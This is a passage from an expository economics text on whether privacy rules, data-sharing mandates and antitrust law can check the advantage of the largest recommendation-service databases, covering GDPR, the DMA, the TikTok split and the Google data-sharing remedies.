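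Growth also provides some protection against manipulation. A larger service has more honest ratings to dilute the false ones, and more data on ordinary behaviour, which makes unusual patterns easier to spot. It can also spread the cost of its security staff over more customers. The protection is weakest for items with few honest ratings. Whether manipulation costs a large service more per customer therefore depends on whether the rewards for cheating grow faster than its defences.

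### Users, product markets or neither

| Possible diseconomy | Does it get worse per customer with more users? | Does it get worse with more product markets? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | No | Yes, if managers neglect small markets or somebody has to test the items |
| Ageing | No, if the firm discards or discounts old records | No, it depends on how quickly each market changes |
| Computing | No | Yes, but newer designs remove much of the increase |
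| Feedback loops | Not clearly, they may depend on the share of choices that the service influences | Not clearly |
| Manipulation | Possibly | Not clearly |

Of the possible costs of size, only manipulation has a plausible direct link to the number of users, and its net effect is unknown. The argument that costs grow with breadth is stronger, although automatic descriptions and cheaper designs have weakened it. These costs are therefore more likely to stop one firm from covering every market than to stop it from dominating a single one. Films, restaurants and holidays could each have a different leading service with a near-monopoly in its market.

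## How privacy choices and privacy law divide preference data

Costs that grow with breadth may keep one firm from covering every market, and customers may also choose to divide their purchases among firms. Nadel expected some customers to do this, for instance by booking holidays through one service and buying books through another, so that no firm saw everything they bought. Lawmakers have since added rules that keep some records apart unless the customer agrees to combine them. The effect on the largest database depends on whether the division separates one person's records in different places or different people's records in the same place.

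### Splitting one person's history

In the earlier error formula, $\sigma^2 + a/h + b/m$, the second term depends on the number of ratings Ruth has given, $h$, and the third depends on the number the film has received, $m$. Suppose she rates 100 films and $a$ is 10, as before. If one service has all her ratings, the second term is 0.1. If she spreads them evenly over four services, each has 25 ratings and the term rises to 0.4.

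If only Ruth does this, the services still know almost as much about each film. If everybody does it, each service also gets only a quarter of each film's ratings. The table shows the error for a rare film with 40 ratings in total, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $b = 20$.

| | Ruth's ratings at each service she uses | The film's ratings at each service | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service has every customer | 100 | 40 | 1.6 |
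| Four services have a quarter of the customers each | 100 | 10 | 3.1 |
| Everybody uses all four services equally | 25 | 10 | 3.4 |

For this film, most of the added error comes from spreading other people's ratings across services. For a film with 40,000 ratings, almost all of it would come from spreading Ruth's own ratings, and the error would rise from 1.10 to 1.40. Customers who split their viewing this way get worse predictions, but they also prevent any service from gaining a lead in data.

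The loss is much smaller if each service covers a different market. Suppose Ruth's 100 ratings are split equally among films, restaurants, books and holidays. The film service has all 25 film ratings whether or not the same firm also sells her books, and lacks only the other 75. Suppose also that her tastes in the other three markets each have a correlation of 0.3 with her taste in films and none with each other. Knowing all three perfectly would remove 27% of the uncertainty about her taste in films on her first visit, but only 1.4% of the uncertainty left after she has rated 25 films.

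Ruth can therefore keep her data from different markets separate and lose little by it, once each service has enough data on her tastes. But this kind of privacy doesn't prevent a monopoly within a market. If everyone keeps their film data separate from their restaurant data but picks the same film service, that service still has everyone's film ratings.

### How many people split their data or refuse tracking

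Nadel gave no evidence that customers would compartmentalise, and this behaviour is hard to measure because people may use several services for reasons other than privacy. Many people use TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, probably because they like what is on all three. A person who buys books on one site and holidays on another may never have thought about privacy. People who connect a personal assistant to their email and shopping accounts are doing the opposite of what Nadel expected.

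Since April 2021, Apple has required apps on its phones to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. A year later, app-measurement firms' estimates of the share who agreed ranged from about a quarter to just under half. By these estimates, at least half of people refused when asked.

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a company that collects data for many online travel sites. When Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, the number of consumers the company could observe fell by 12.5%, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. Aridor, Che and Salz argue that people who used to delete their cookies, the small files that identify a browser, now refused consent instead. Each deletion had made the same person look like a new customer with a short history.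 If they are right, the company mostly lost records that were of little use for prediction.

The design of the question probably explains part of the difference. Most websites that asked for consent in 2018 offered a button to accept everything, and people who wanted to refuse had to look under "more options". *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), a report by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), describes a similar problem at Meta. From November 2024, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU first chose between paying for a service without adverts and using it free with them. The option of less personalised adverts came only after a screen with the message that they were "all set", so BEUC thinks it highly likely that the vast majority never saw it. A low refusal rate under such a design is weak evidence of what people want.

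Fewer figures are available for personalised feeds than for adverts, and the two may differ. A person may dislike a shoe advert that follows them from site to site but still like a video app that tailors its suggestions to their sense of humour.

### What each rule separates

The GDPR covers almost any record that can be linked to a person, including IP addresses and cookies. A company needs a legal ground for using such records. Regulators consider consent the most suitable ground for websites and the outside companies that serve them. To consent, people must opt in, and the request must list the purposes and every company that will receive the data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. A film service that bases recommendations on its own customers' viewing may be able to rely on another ground, so the law most restricts data that passes between companies. The GDPR also lets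 people take their data to a competitor, much as Nadel proposed.

Apple's prompt is a company rule, not a law. It applies when an app's owner links its data with other companies' data for advertising, or passes data to brokers. It doesn't apply when a company combines data from its own apps, or uses people's activity in an app to make recommendations there. In March 2025, the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt. The authority accepted the prompt's aim but objected to its design, which it found especially harmful to small publishers that depend on other companies' data.

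The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how a single company combines personal data. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a person's consent to combine their data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from other companies. The gatekeeper must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent service. According to BEUC, the law built on a 2019 decision in which the German competition authority stopped Meta from combining users' data from different sources without their consent.

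In a summary of its compliance report, Meta (2026) describes how it applies the rule. People in the EU can keep their Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp accounts separate, or link them and let Meta combine the data. Those who keep them separate lose features such as posting to two apps at once, but Meta says that nothing else about the service changes.

In November 2023, Meta asked users either to accept fully personalised adverts or to pay for a version without adverts. It added a free option with less personalised adverts a year later. In April 2025, the European Commission found that the original choice broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million. Meta has appealed. The European Commission (2025) announced in December that Meta would offer users an effective choice between sharing all their data and sharing less, and that the Commission would afterwards gather evidence on how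 many people took up each option. Meta introduced new screens in January 2026 and planned to stop users from dismissing them from March.

BEUC found Meta's new screens better but still unlawful. The less personalised option comes with ad breaks, which BEUC considers a penalty for choosing it, since Meta doesn't need to interrupt people just because it has less data. The screens also start from each person's earlier setting, which for most people is probably full personalisation. BEUC wants the Commission to impose regular fines until Meta complies.

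The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. A chronological feed would qualify, as would a list of what is popular in a country. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make this option easy to reach and to stop its apps from switching people back to the profiled feed. In July 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram break the DSA through addictive design. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation among the features at issue, along with endless scrolling and autoplaying videos.

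| Rule | What stays apart unless the person agrees | What the company can still keep together |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data held by different companies, and data collected for different purposes | Records it has a legal ground to use |
| Apple's prompt | A company's app data and other companies' data, for advertising | Everything from its own apps |
| DMA, Article 5(2) | One person's data in a gatekeeper's different services | Everybody's data within one service |
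| DSA feed option | A person's profile and the ranking of their feed, if they choose that option | The records themselves |

None of these rules stops a service from combining the records that different people leave with it. If Ruth refuses to link her accounts, Instagram can still learn about a video from everyone who watches it there. Article 5(2) mainly limits economies of scope, and could slow the domino effect from one market to the next. The DSA option may leave the database almost intact, since a person can choose an unprofiled feed while the service keeps recording which videos are popular. But that person gives up most of the benefit of the database. In the Alibaba experiment, clicks on recommendations fell by about three-quarters without personal data, which suggests that few people would enjoy an unprofiled feed.

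### When a ban on sharing helps the largest firm

Privacy rules can also strengthen the largest company. Suppose a large company has 100 of Ruth's film ratings, and five small companies have 20 each. If the five pool their records, each can use 100 ratings, as many as the large company. A ban on pooling leaves each small company with only 20, so $a/h$ stays at 0.1 for the large company and rises to 0.5 for the others.

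The small companies could undo this division by merging, because the law treats the combined records as the merged company's own, at least if its customers have agreed to how it uses them. Nadel foresaw such mergers. Article 5(2) weakens the incentive to merge for gatekeepers, which have to ask users before combining data even after buying the company that holds it, but it doesn't apply to smaller firms.

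Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, describe other ways a privacy law can favour large firms. Large firms can spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over more customers, and people may be more willing to give consent to a firm they know. Business partners may also prefer a large supplier because it offers a better product or seems less likely to get them into legal trouble. They tested this last possibility when the GDPR took effect on May 25, 2018.

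The researchers studied the outside vendors that websites use to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or add sharing buttons. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so software can detect them. The researchers took the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, more than 27,000 in all. They visited each site repeatedly during 2018 through a connection that made them look like a user in France, and recorded which vendors the browser contacted.

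Before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after the deadline, that number had fallen by about 15%, and three-quarters of the drop had come within two days of the deadline. Sites cut advertising vendors most, by 24%.

To see who lost, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. If every vendor had lost the same proportion of its sites, the index would not have changed. It rose instead:

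| | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25% |
| Measuring visitors | 4,116 | 4,355 | +6% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +4% |
| All vendors except Google's and Facebook's | 46 | 43 | −6% |

The levels in the first two rows are low partly because a site may use several advertising vendors at once, and because the first row counts all types of vendor as one market. The changes are more informative. Google and Facebook each took a larger share of a smaller market, and they account for the whole rise in the overall index, since concentration among the remaining vendors fell. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time.

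Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data and by 6% among other vendors, which suggests that the law caused the increase. The increase was similar whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, so it seems to have come more from websites' choice of vendors than from visitors' answers.

By the end of 2018, about six months later, the number of vendors per site and the overall index had returned to their original levels. Advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated than before, and the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), notes that regulators had scrutinised this category most closely. The rebound is harder to interpret than the drop. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, which could have masked a lasting effect. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have gone back to old partners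 once they saw that no fines followed. The effect might have lasted longer if enforcement had been strict from the start.

Johnson and colleagues studied websites and their suppliers, not people choosing a recommendation service. They counted the sites each supplier reached but didn't measure prices or the accuracy of predictions. Their result is good evidence that limiting the transfer of data between companies can shift business towards the largest ones for a time, but it doesn't show that the accuracy gap between large and small services grew.

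### The division of TikTok

Privacy rules usually let the individual decide, but the American government forced TikTok to divide its database for everyone in the country, on grounds of national security. A 2024 law banned the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The sale closed on January 22, 2026. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of the new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%.

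The recommendation algorithm was the most delicate part of the TikTok deal. Axios' *Inside Trump's deal to save TikTok* (2025) describes a plan in which ByteDance would lease a copy of its algorithm to the American venture and keep using the original elsewhere. The venture would then retrain the recommendation algorithms using only American users' data, according to Fortune (2026).

A copy of a trained model keeps some of what it learned from users elsewhere, such as how types of video relate to each other, but this knowledge would become outdated without new data from foreign viewers. Ruth's own history on TikTok would stay with the American service, so the term $a/h$ in the error formula wouldn't change. The error from having few viewers should rise for videos that are also watched abroad. Suppose a Korean cookery video has 600 viewers, of whom 100 are American. With $b = 20$, losing the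 foreign viewers raises this error from 0.03 to 0.2. For a video with 60 viewers, of whom 10 are American, it rises from 0.33 to 2. A video that only Americans watch loses no viewing data, and predictions for it might even improve if foreign tastes had been misleading the model. The service should still have plenty of data on anything widely popular in the United States.

Before the sale, the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, asked whether the venture could keep up its level of service without ByteDance's engineers and strategic support, and whether maintenance by those engineers would give them access to American data. No published study appears to have measured whether recommendations became better or worse after the separation. A test could compare how long Americans and Canadians watched before and after the retraining, but it would have to account for people who left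 because of the new owners.

It is also uncertain how complete the division is. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that the venture has authority over American data protection, content moderation and the security of the algorithm, while TikTok's global business keeps advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States. These activities produce some of the most useful records of what people want. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) compares TikTok's privacy policies from before and after the sale. The 2024 policy let other companies in the corporate group access user data remotely only "as needed", and the 2026 policy dropped that limit. The comparison does not show what anyone has done with the data.

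The Justice Department takes a firmer view. In an opinion on whether officials may have the app on government phones, it concluded that American interests control the venture both formally and in practice. In *Bytedance stories*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick, Bode and Gellis mock this reasoning because the law refers to ownership and ByteDance still owns almost a fifth of the venture. They add that users never had to download a new app.

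Even a complete separation of the American TikTok from ByteDance's would not add a competitor, because the two serve different countries. A viewer in Ohio has the same number of short-video apps to choose from as before. If TikTok's American users had instead been divided evenly between two services, each would have had half the records and a reason to compete for the other's users.

### Learning without collecting the records

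Two techniques aim to protect privacy while still letting a service learn from many people. Federated learning leaves the records on people's own devices. In a latent-factor service, Ruth's phone would store her ratings and her position on the factors. Training would go like this:

1. The company sends the current positions of the films to her phone.
2. The phone compares its predictions with her ratings and works out how each film's position should move to reduce the error.
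3. It sends back these adjustments but not the ratings.
4. The company averages the adjustments from many phones, moves the films and starts again.

If every phone took part in every round and made one adjustment at a time, the result would be the same as if the company had all the ratings in one place. Real systems lose some accuracy because phones are often offline and make several adjustments before reporting, to send less data. Phones whose owners have different tastes can then adjust the same film in conflicting directions. The model also has to be small enough for a phone, unlike the large sequence models at LinkedIn or Kuaishou.

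The adjustments themselves can reveal which films a person has rated, because Ruth's phone would adjust the model's entry for *Heat* only if she had rated it. Companies can use encryption that shows them only the sum of many people's adjustments. But federated learning doesn't reduce the largest firm's advantage, because a service with ten times as many users still gets adjustments from ten times as many phones. It could help smaller firms more if several of them trained a model together without showing each other their customers' records.

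Differential privacy limits what anybody can infer about one person from the result of a calculation. The usual method is to add random noise. A calculation $M$ meets the standard if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, because the result would be almost equally likely without Ruth's true data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, her data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

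Suppose a service wants to publish a film's average rating on a scale from 0 to 10. With $m$ ratings, one person can move the average by at most $10/m$. The Laplace mechanism, a standard method, adds noise in proportion to that figure, with a variance of $200/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. If people don't trust the service, each of them can add noise to their own rating before sending it. The noise variance of the average is then $200/(\varepsilon^2 m)$, which is $m$ times as large, because each rating has to be protected separately. The table compares both with the ordinary error $b/m$, for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $b = 20$.

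| Ratings of the film | Ordinary error | Added if the service adds the noise | Added if each person adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.000002 | 0.02 |

If each person adds noise to their own ratings to protect their privacy, every film needs eleven times as many ratings for the same accuracy. Popular films lose almost no accuracy if the service adds the noise instead, but the error for a film with ten ratings doubles.

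The example protects only one rating per person. To protect all 20 of Ruth's ratings at the same overall $\varepsilon$, the simplest method divides $\varepsilon$ by 20 for each film, which multiplies the variance of the noise by 400. A film would then need 4,000 ratings before the noise fell to the size of the ordinary error. More sophisticated methods need less noise, and the loss of accuracy can be small in a large database. McSherry and Mironov (2009), in *Differentially Private Recommender Systems*, adapted several leading methods to Netflix's ratings and found no significant loss of accuracy. That database had about 100 million ratings of nearly 18,000 films, an average of more than 5,000 per film.

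The same protection would reduce a small service's accuracy more. With ten times as many ratings, the ordinary error is a tenth as large, but the error from the noise a service adds is a hundredth as large. In the first two rows of the table, the service with 100 ratings has a tenth of the smaller one's error without noise and about an eighteenth once both add it. A law that required every service to add such noise would therefore widen the leader's advantage on rare films.

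## Antitrust rules on bundling and on sharing data

Privacy rules let a service combine data on everything its own customers do there, so one firm may still come to own the dominant preference database in a market. Competition law can stop the owner from using the database to take over other markets, or make the owner share data with competitors. Neither American nor European law prohibits monopoly as such. A firm that won its customers with better recommendations usually has to do something more before a court will intervene.

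### Selling one service only with another

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. American courts generally treat it as illegal if the products are separate, the seller has market power in the first, and the arrangement affects a substantial amount of trade in the second. Suppose a film service owns the only good preference database and lets cinemas use its recommendations only if they also use its ticketing system. A rival ticketing firm could lose the cinemas' business even if its system were better and cheaper.

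Nadel expected that policymakers would have to prevent such bundling if a database became a monopoly. He also expected them to struggle to decide where one product ends and the next begins, as the district court did with software in *United States v. Microsoft*.

Bundling is harder to judge with preference databases, because combining data from different markets can improve the recommendations. A firm that sold film and restaurant recommendations only as a package could argue that the film data makes its restaurant recommendations more accurate. But film data helps mainly with new customers, so the argument is weak for established ones. The firm could also offer the package while selling each service separately.

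A ban on tying would stop the firm from forcing customers to take its film and restaurant services together, but it would still let the firm open a restaurant service and use its film data there.

In a current example, Google's Android agreements required phone makers that wanted its app shop to install its search app and browser too. In July, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) upheld a fine of €4.125 billion, eight years after the European Commission first penalised Google. The Court held that a court can find such an infringement without always working out what would have happened without the agreements. This makes tying cases easier to prove, since nobody can observe the market shares that firms would have had without the tie.

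### A duty to give competitors access

Under the essential facilities doctrine, a firm that controls an input its competitors need and can't replicate has to let them use it on reasonable terms. In the classic case, in 1912, the US Supreme Court required a group of railways to open the railway bridges and terminal at St. Louis to other railways. American courts that apply the doctrine usually ask whether a monopolist controls the facility, whether a competitor could reasonably duplicate it, whether the monopolist has refused access, and whether access is feasible. The Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognised the doctrine.

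Sharing a database is more feasible than sharing a bridge, because any number of firms can use the same records at once. Whether a competitor could duplicate the database depends on the learning curve. A film service with a million customers may predict responses to popular films about as well as the leader without the leader's data. A search engine as small as Cliqz would struggle to collect enough clicks on rare queries. Even so, a court might decide that somewhat worse predictions are only a disadvantage and don't make the data essential.

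Nadel doubted that treating these databases as essential facilities would serve the public, though he thought the question deserved more study. Elsewhere in his article, he worried that firms might not invest in collecting data if they couldn't earn enough from it, but he also worried that too large a reward for the first firm could discourage later inventors.

Nadel was more willing to support access for sellers who want a dominant service to list their products. The Federal Trade Commission had once sued the publisher of the *Official Airline Guide* for unfairly excluding some airlines. Nadel preferred to handle such cases through clear, general rules against discrimination rather than private lawsuits before judges without specialist knowledge. Such a rule helps an airline get listed in the guide but doesn't give a competing guide any data.

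### The case for compulsory sharing

A law can require firms to share data without a court having to decide whether competitors need it. Prüfer proposes in *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets* that dominant firms share anonymised records of their users' choices and characteristics but keep their algorithms private. He treats the records as a by-product of running the service. Algorithms take deliberate investment, and he expects firms to invest much less in them if they have to reveal them.

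The proposal builds on his model with Schottmüller, in which improvements cost a smaller firm more because it has less data. If both firms had everybody's records, the smaller one would lose this disadvantage and have more reason to keep investing.

Prüfer rejects breaking up the dominant firm because he thinks the market would tip again. Even if a search engine split into two identical halves, only one could keep the old web address. That half would attract slightly more users, collect more data and pull ahead.

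In the small model of the feedback loop, once both firms have the same data, the leader keeps only the share that its other advantages would earn. If those advantages alone would produce a 60:40 split, sharing reduces the leader's eventual share from 98% to 60% when $\gamma\beta$ is 0.9, and from 69% to 60% when it is 0.5. With the value of about 0.02 implied by the estimates for Bing, Google's 89% share would fall by less than half a percentage point, in line with the simulation in which sharing data with Bing left Google's share unchanged. Sharing therefore helps most where the loop is strong, and Prüfer's claim that it benefits society also applies only to such markets.

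### How sharing can leave customers worse off

Hagiu and Wright object that a rival may stop competing for customers if it expects to receive the leader's data anyway. In the earlier example, the incumbent's service was worth £15 a year to each customer, and the entrant's rose from £10 to £14 and then £18 as it learned. The entrant won customers by charging £5 below cost in the first year and £1 below in the second.

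Now suppose the incumbent has to hand over each year's data at the end of the year, and the entrant learns as much from it as from serving the customers itself. The entrant no longer has a reason to sell below cost. The incumbent can then charge £5 above cost in the first year and £1 above in the second without losing any customers. The table shows what each customer gets, which is the value of the service minus any markup over cost or plus any discount below it.

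| | No sharing, entrant sells below cost | Sharing | No sharing, entrant can't afford to sell below cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | £15 | £10 | £10 |
| Year 2 | £15 | £14 | £10 |
| Each later year | £15 | £15 | £10 |

Sharing data costs customers £6 over two years if the entrant would otherwise have competed hard. If the entrant would never have competed hard, customers gain £4 in the second year and £5 in each later year. Hagiu and Wright conclude that the net effect could be positive or negative.

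Prüfer expects smaller firms to give up unless data is shared, because the leader can cheaply imitate their improvements. The disagreement is therefore largely about what small firms would do without shared data. Many recommendation services are also free, so users have less of a discount to lose. But firms can compete for users in other ways, as Meta did when it spent $4 billion on Reels in a year, and firms that expect free data could cut that spending too.

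### A smaller search company and the leader's suggestions

In *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen (2026) tested what a smaller company gains from a leader's data. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggested searches to about 100 million people a month. When someone started typing, the company took possible suggestions from its own records and from the market leader's autocomplete service, and ranked them together.

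The researchers randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into two groups for 108 days. One group continued as before. The company used the same ranking algorithm for the other group, but with only its own suggestions.

Losing the leader's suggestions reduced the click-through rate on suggestions by 4.6% on average, and by more among heavy users. A 10% change in clicks on suggestions also changed clicks on the top search result by 1.85%, so a 4.6% drop would reduce those clicks by about 0.9%.

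The damage shrank over time, with the click-through rate on suggestions 8.1% to 9% lower in the first three weeks and 3.6% to 4.5% lower in the last three or four. The loss was smaller for queries on which the company had collected more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues infer that the company's own suggestions improved as it accumulated data, and that relying on the leader had slowed this improvement. They ruled out several other explanations, such as users adapting to the change. But the evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive, because they randomised access to the leader's suggestions and not the amount of internal data.

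Users without the leader's suggestions were still clicking less at the end, so the company hadn't become better off without those suggestions. In a second experiment, the company kept the leader's suggestions but ranked them lower, which may preserve some of the benefit while letting the company learn.

The company received finished suggestions, which competed with its own for clicks. Raw search records would not compete for clicks, and a company would have to develop its own system to use them. An order to share records may therefore create less dependence than researchers found in the experiment.

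### What Google has to share in Europe

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google began offering this data in March 2024, but only one company bought a licence, and only for a small sample. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must comply. The decision is binding and requires sharing to start in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

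The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, explains the decision in detail. Google has to share data on what people searched for, which results they saw, where each result appeared on the page and what they did with it. In principle, it must share all such data it collects to improve its own search engine, subject to anonymisation. Google keeps its algorithms, as Prüfer proposed, and doesn't share account information or search histories.

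PPC Land's account of the full decision shows how far it goes beyond Google's earlier offer:

| | Google's earlier offer | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test for rare queries | At least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed the identical query within 13 months | More than 50 signed-in users in Europe had used each term in the query within 13 months |
| Different queries removed by this test | 90–100% | 10–20% |
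| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | A record of each search |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | As recent as technically feasible, but at least seven days |
| Location | Country | Region, if enough people there search in the same way |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they search the web |

The first row matters most for accuracy, because a small search engine gains most from data on rare queries. If only one person has ever searched for "late pharmacy near Ghent station", Google's test would have removed the query, while the Commission's test keeps it because each word is common.

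To qualify, a company must have offered search in the EU for at least two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million of investment. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a country that poses a serious security risk. An independent auditor must approve each company's safeguards before the company receives any data.

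A chatbot company can use the data to improve how its product finds web pages, but not to train a general-purpose AI model. No recipient may use it for advertising or to copy Google's results systematically. Each can receive data for up to five years. The Commission says this limit encourages companies to develop their own technology.

Google had charged between €1.50 and €9 per thousand queries, or up to €9.9 million for three months of European data, according to PPC Land. Under the decision, Google can recover only the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. It can charge very large companies an additional margin, but not small and medium-sized ones. The price no longer depends on what the data is worth to the buyer.

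### The dispute over privacy

Google has to anonymise the data in several steps:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses, exact times and other details that could identify the searcher. This leaves a "haystack" of loose queries, although up to three closely connected searches can stay together.
2. It removes queries that contain rare terms, such as a private person's name or a password, and queries that are unusually long.
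3. It puts each searcher in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. If the group is too small, Google replaces the region with the country, and it removes the record if that isn't enough.

The Commission says 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must also keep the data separate from their other records and not try to identify anyone.

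Google says the decision would make it share people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). According to PPC Land, Google tested an earlier draft on a week of Irish searches and said it had identified several people in under two hours. Google also argued that data must be fully anonymous before it leaves the company, and that contracts can't make up for any remaining risk.

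The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months and selected the worst cases. It also said that Google had not shown that anyone could identify people on a large scale, or pick a particular person and find their searches. The draft had required groups of only 50, so Google's result does not directly show how risky the final version is.

Two outside experts working for the Commission tried to link different searches by the same person. In groups of 1,000 queries, they were right as little as 10% of the time for queries on similar topics, and did little better than chance for unrelated ones. For nearly identical queries, they were right about 50% of the time, even in groups of 5,000. Linking nearly identical queries reveals less about a person than linking unrelated ones, but the experts' success shows that the technical steps don't remove all the risk.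 The Commission relies on contracts and audits to control the remaining risk.

Google challenged the decision in the EU's courts in late September, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports. It also asked for a suspension of the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A suspension could delay the data sharing, which is due to start in January.

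### The remedy in United States v. Google

In the United States, a court ordered Google to share data as a remedy for illegal conduct. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine. He therefore didn't need to decide whether its data was an essential facility.

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to give qualifying competitors a one-time copy of data from its search index, the catalogue of web pages from which it draws results. According to AlgeriaTech, Google also has to share anonymised records of queries and clicks and let competitors show its search adverts. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, or to ban all payments for default placement. Competitors pay the marginal cost of providing the data, PPC Land reports, which is close to the European rule.

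Google is appealing the order to share data, according to heise online's *Google fights monopoly ruling* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February 2026, seeking stronger remedies. When The American Bazaar reported on the case, the department had not yet filed its response to Google's arguments, and a win for Google could still overturn the sharing order.

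The shared data could help an AI company that starts with little search data more than it would help Bing.

### Why taste histories are harder to share

A search record is useful on its own. If 500 people typed a query and 400 of them chose the third result, a competitor can learn to move that result up without knowing what else any of them searched for.

A single film rating is much less informative. In the first table of ratings, *Heat* received 4, 1, 9 and 7. A competitor that received only these ratings could calculate their average, 5.25, but wouldn't know that the 4 came from Omar, who also gave *Rush Hour* a 10 and *Casablanca* a 0. Without knowing which ratings came from the same person, it couldn't find Ruth's nearest neighbour or work out the latent factors, so it could only base its recommendations to her on what was popular.

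Keeping each person's ratings together preserves this information but makes people easier to identify. If one person in ten shares any given rating of Ruth's, and the ratings are unrelated, only one person in 100,000 would share a given five of them, and one in 100 million would share a given eight. Somebody who learned eight of her ratings from conversation or social media could probably find her record and read all the others. Nadel's second premise depends on the same arithmetic.

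Shared data can reveal who people are even after their names are removed. In 2006, the internet company AOL published search logs in which it had replaced each person's name with a code. All of a person's searches had the same code, so people could identify one woman by combining clues from her searches, such as a surname and a local landscaper.

A film service could instead share each film's position on the latent factors. A competitor could then use its own customers' ratings to place them on those factors, without seeing anyone else's history. But this would share the results of the leader's modelling as well as its data, which Prüfer wants to avoid. It could also make the competitor dependent on the leader, as finished search suggestions did in China.

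### What customers can take with them

Customers can consent to share their own histories, which avoids much of the problem of anonymisation. The GDPR's right to data portability lets people ask a company for their personal data and take it to a competitor. Nadel suggested American medical records as a model. Doctors generally own the records, but more than forty states gave patients some right of access, and many limited the price of copies. He worried that without such limits, firms would charge customers far more than the cost of providing their data.

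In the earlier example of two recommendation services, Ruth got 90 good recommendations in 100 from her old service and would have got 65 from the rival. If she brings her history, the rival gets 75 right, so she loses 15 by moving instead of 25. Joan has no history with either service, so portability makes no difference to her choice.

Prüfer argues that data portability won't stop a market from tipping. One reason is that the old service can keep its copy of a customer's history after the customer exports it. Another is that the right to portability doesn't cover what the service has learned by combining millions of people's records.

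However, each exported history keeps one person's choices together, so it can help a rival learn how films relate. In the Netflix study, a model of viewing needed about 600,000 people's records to outperform one based mainly on human descriptions of the titles. A recommender might need more or fewer, but a rival could learn a lot if a small fraction of the leader's customers agreed to share their histories. Those who did might be unusually keen film fans, which could make the rival's predictions less accurate for everyone else.
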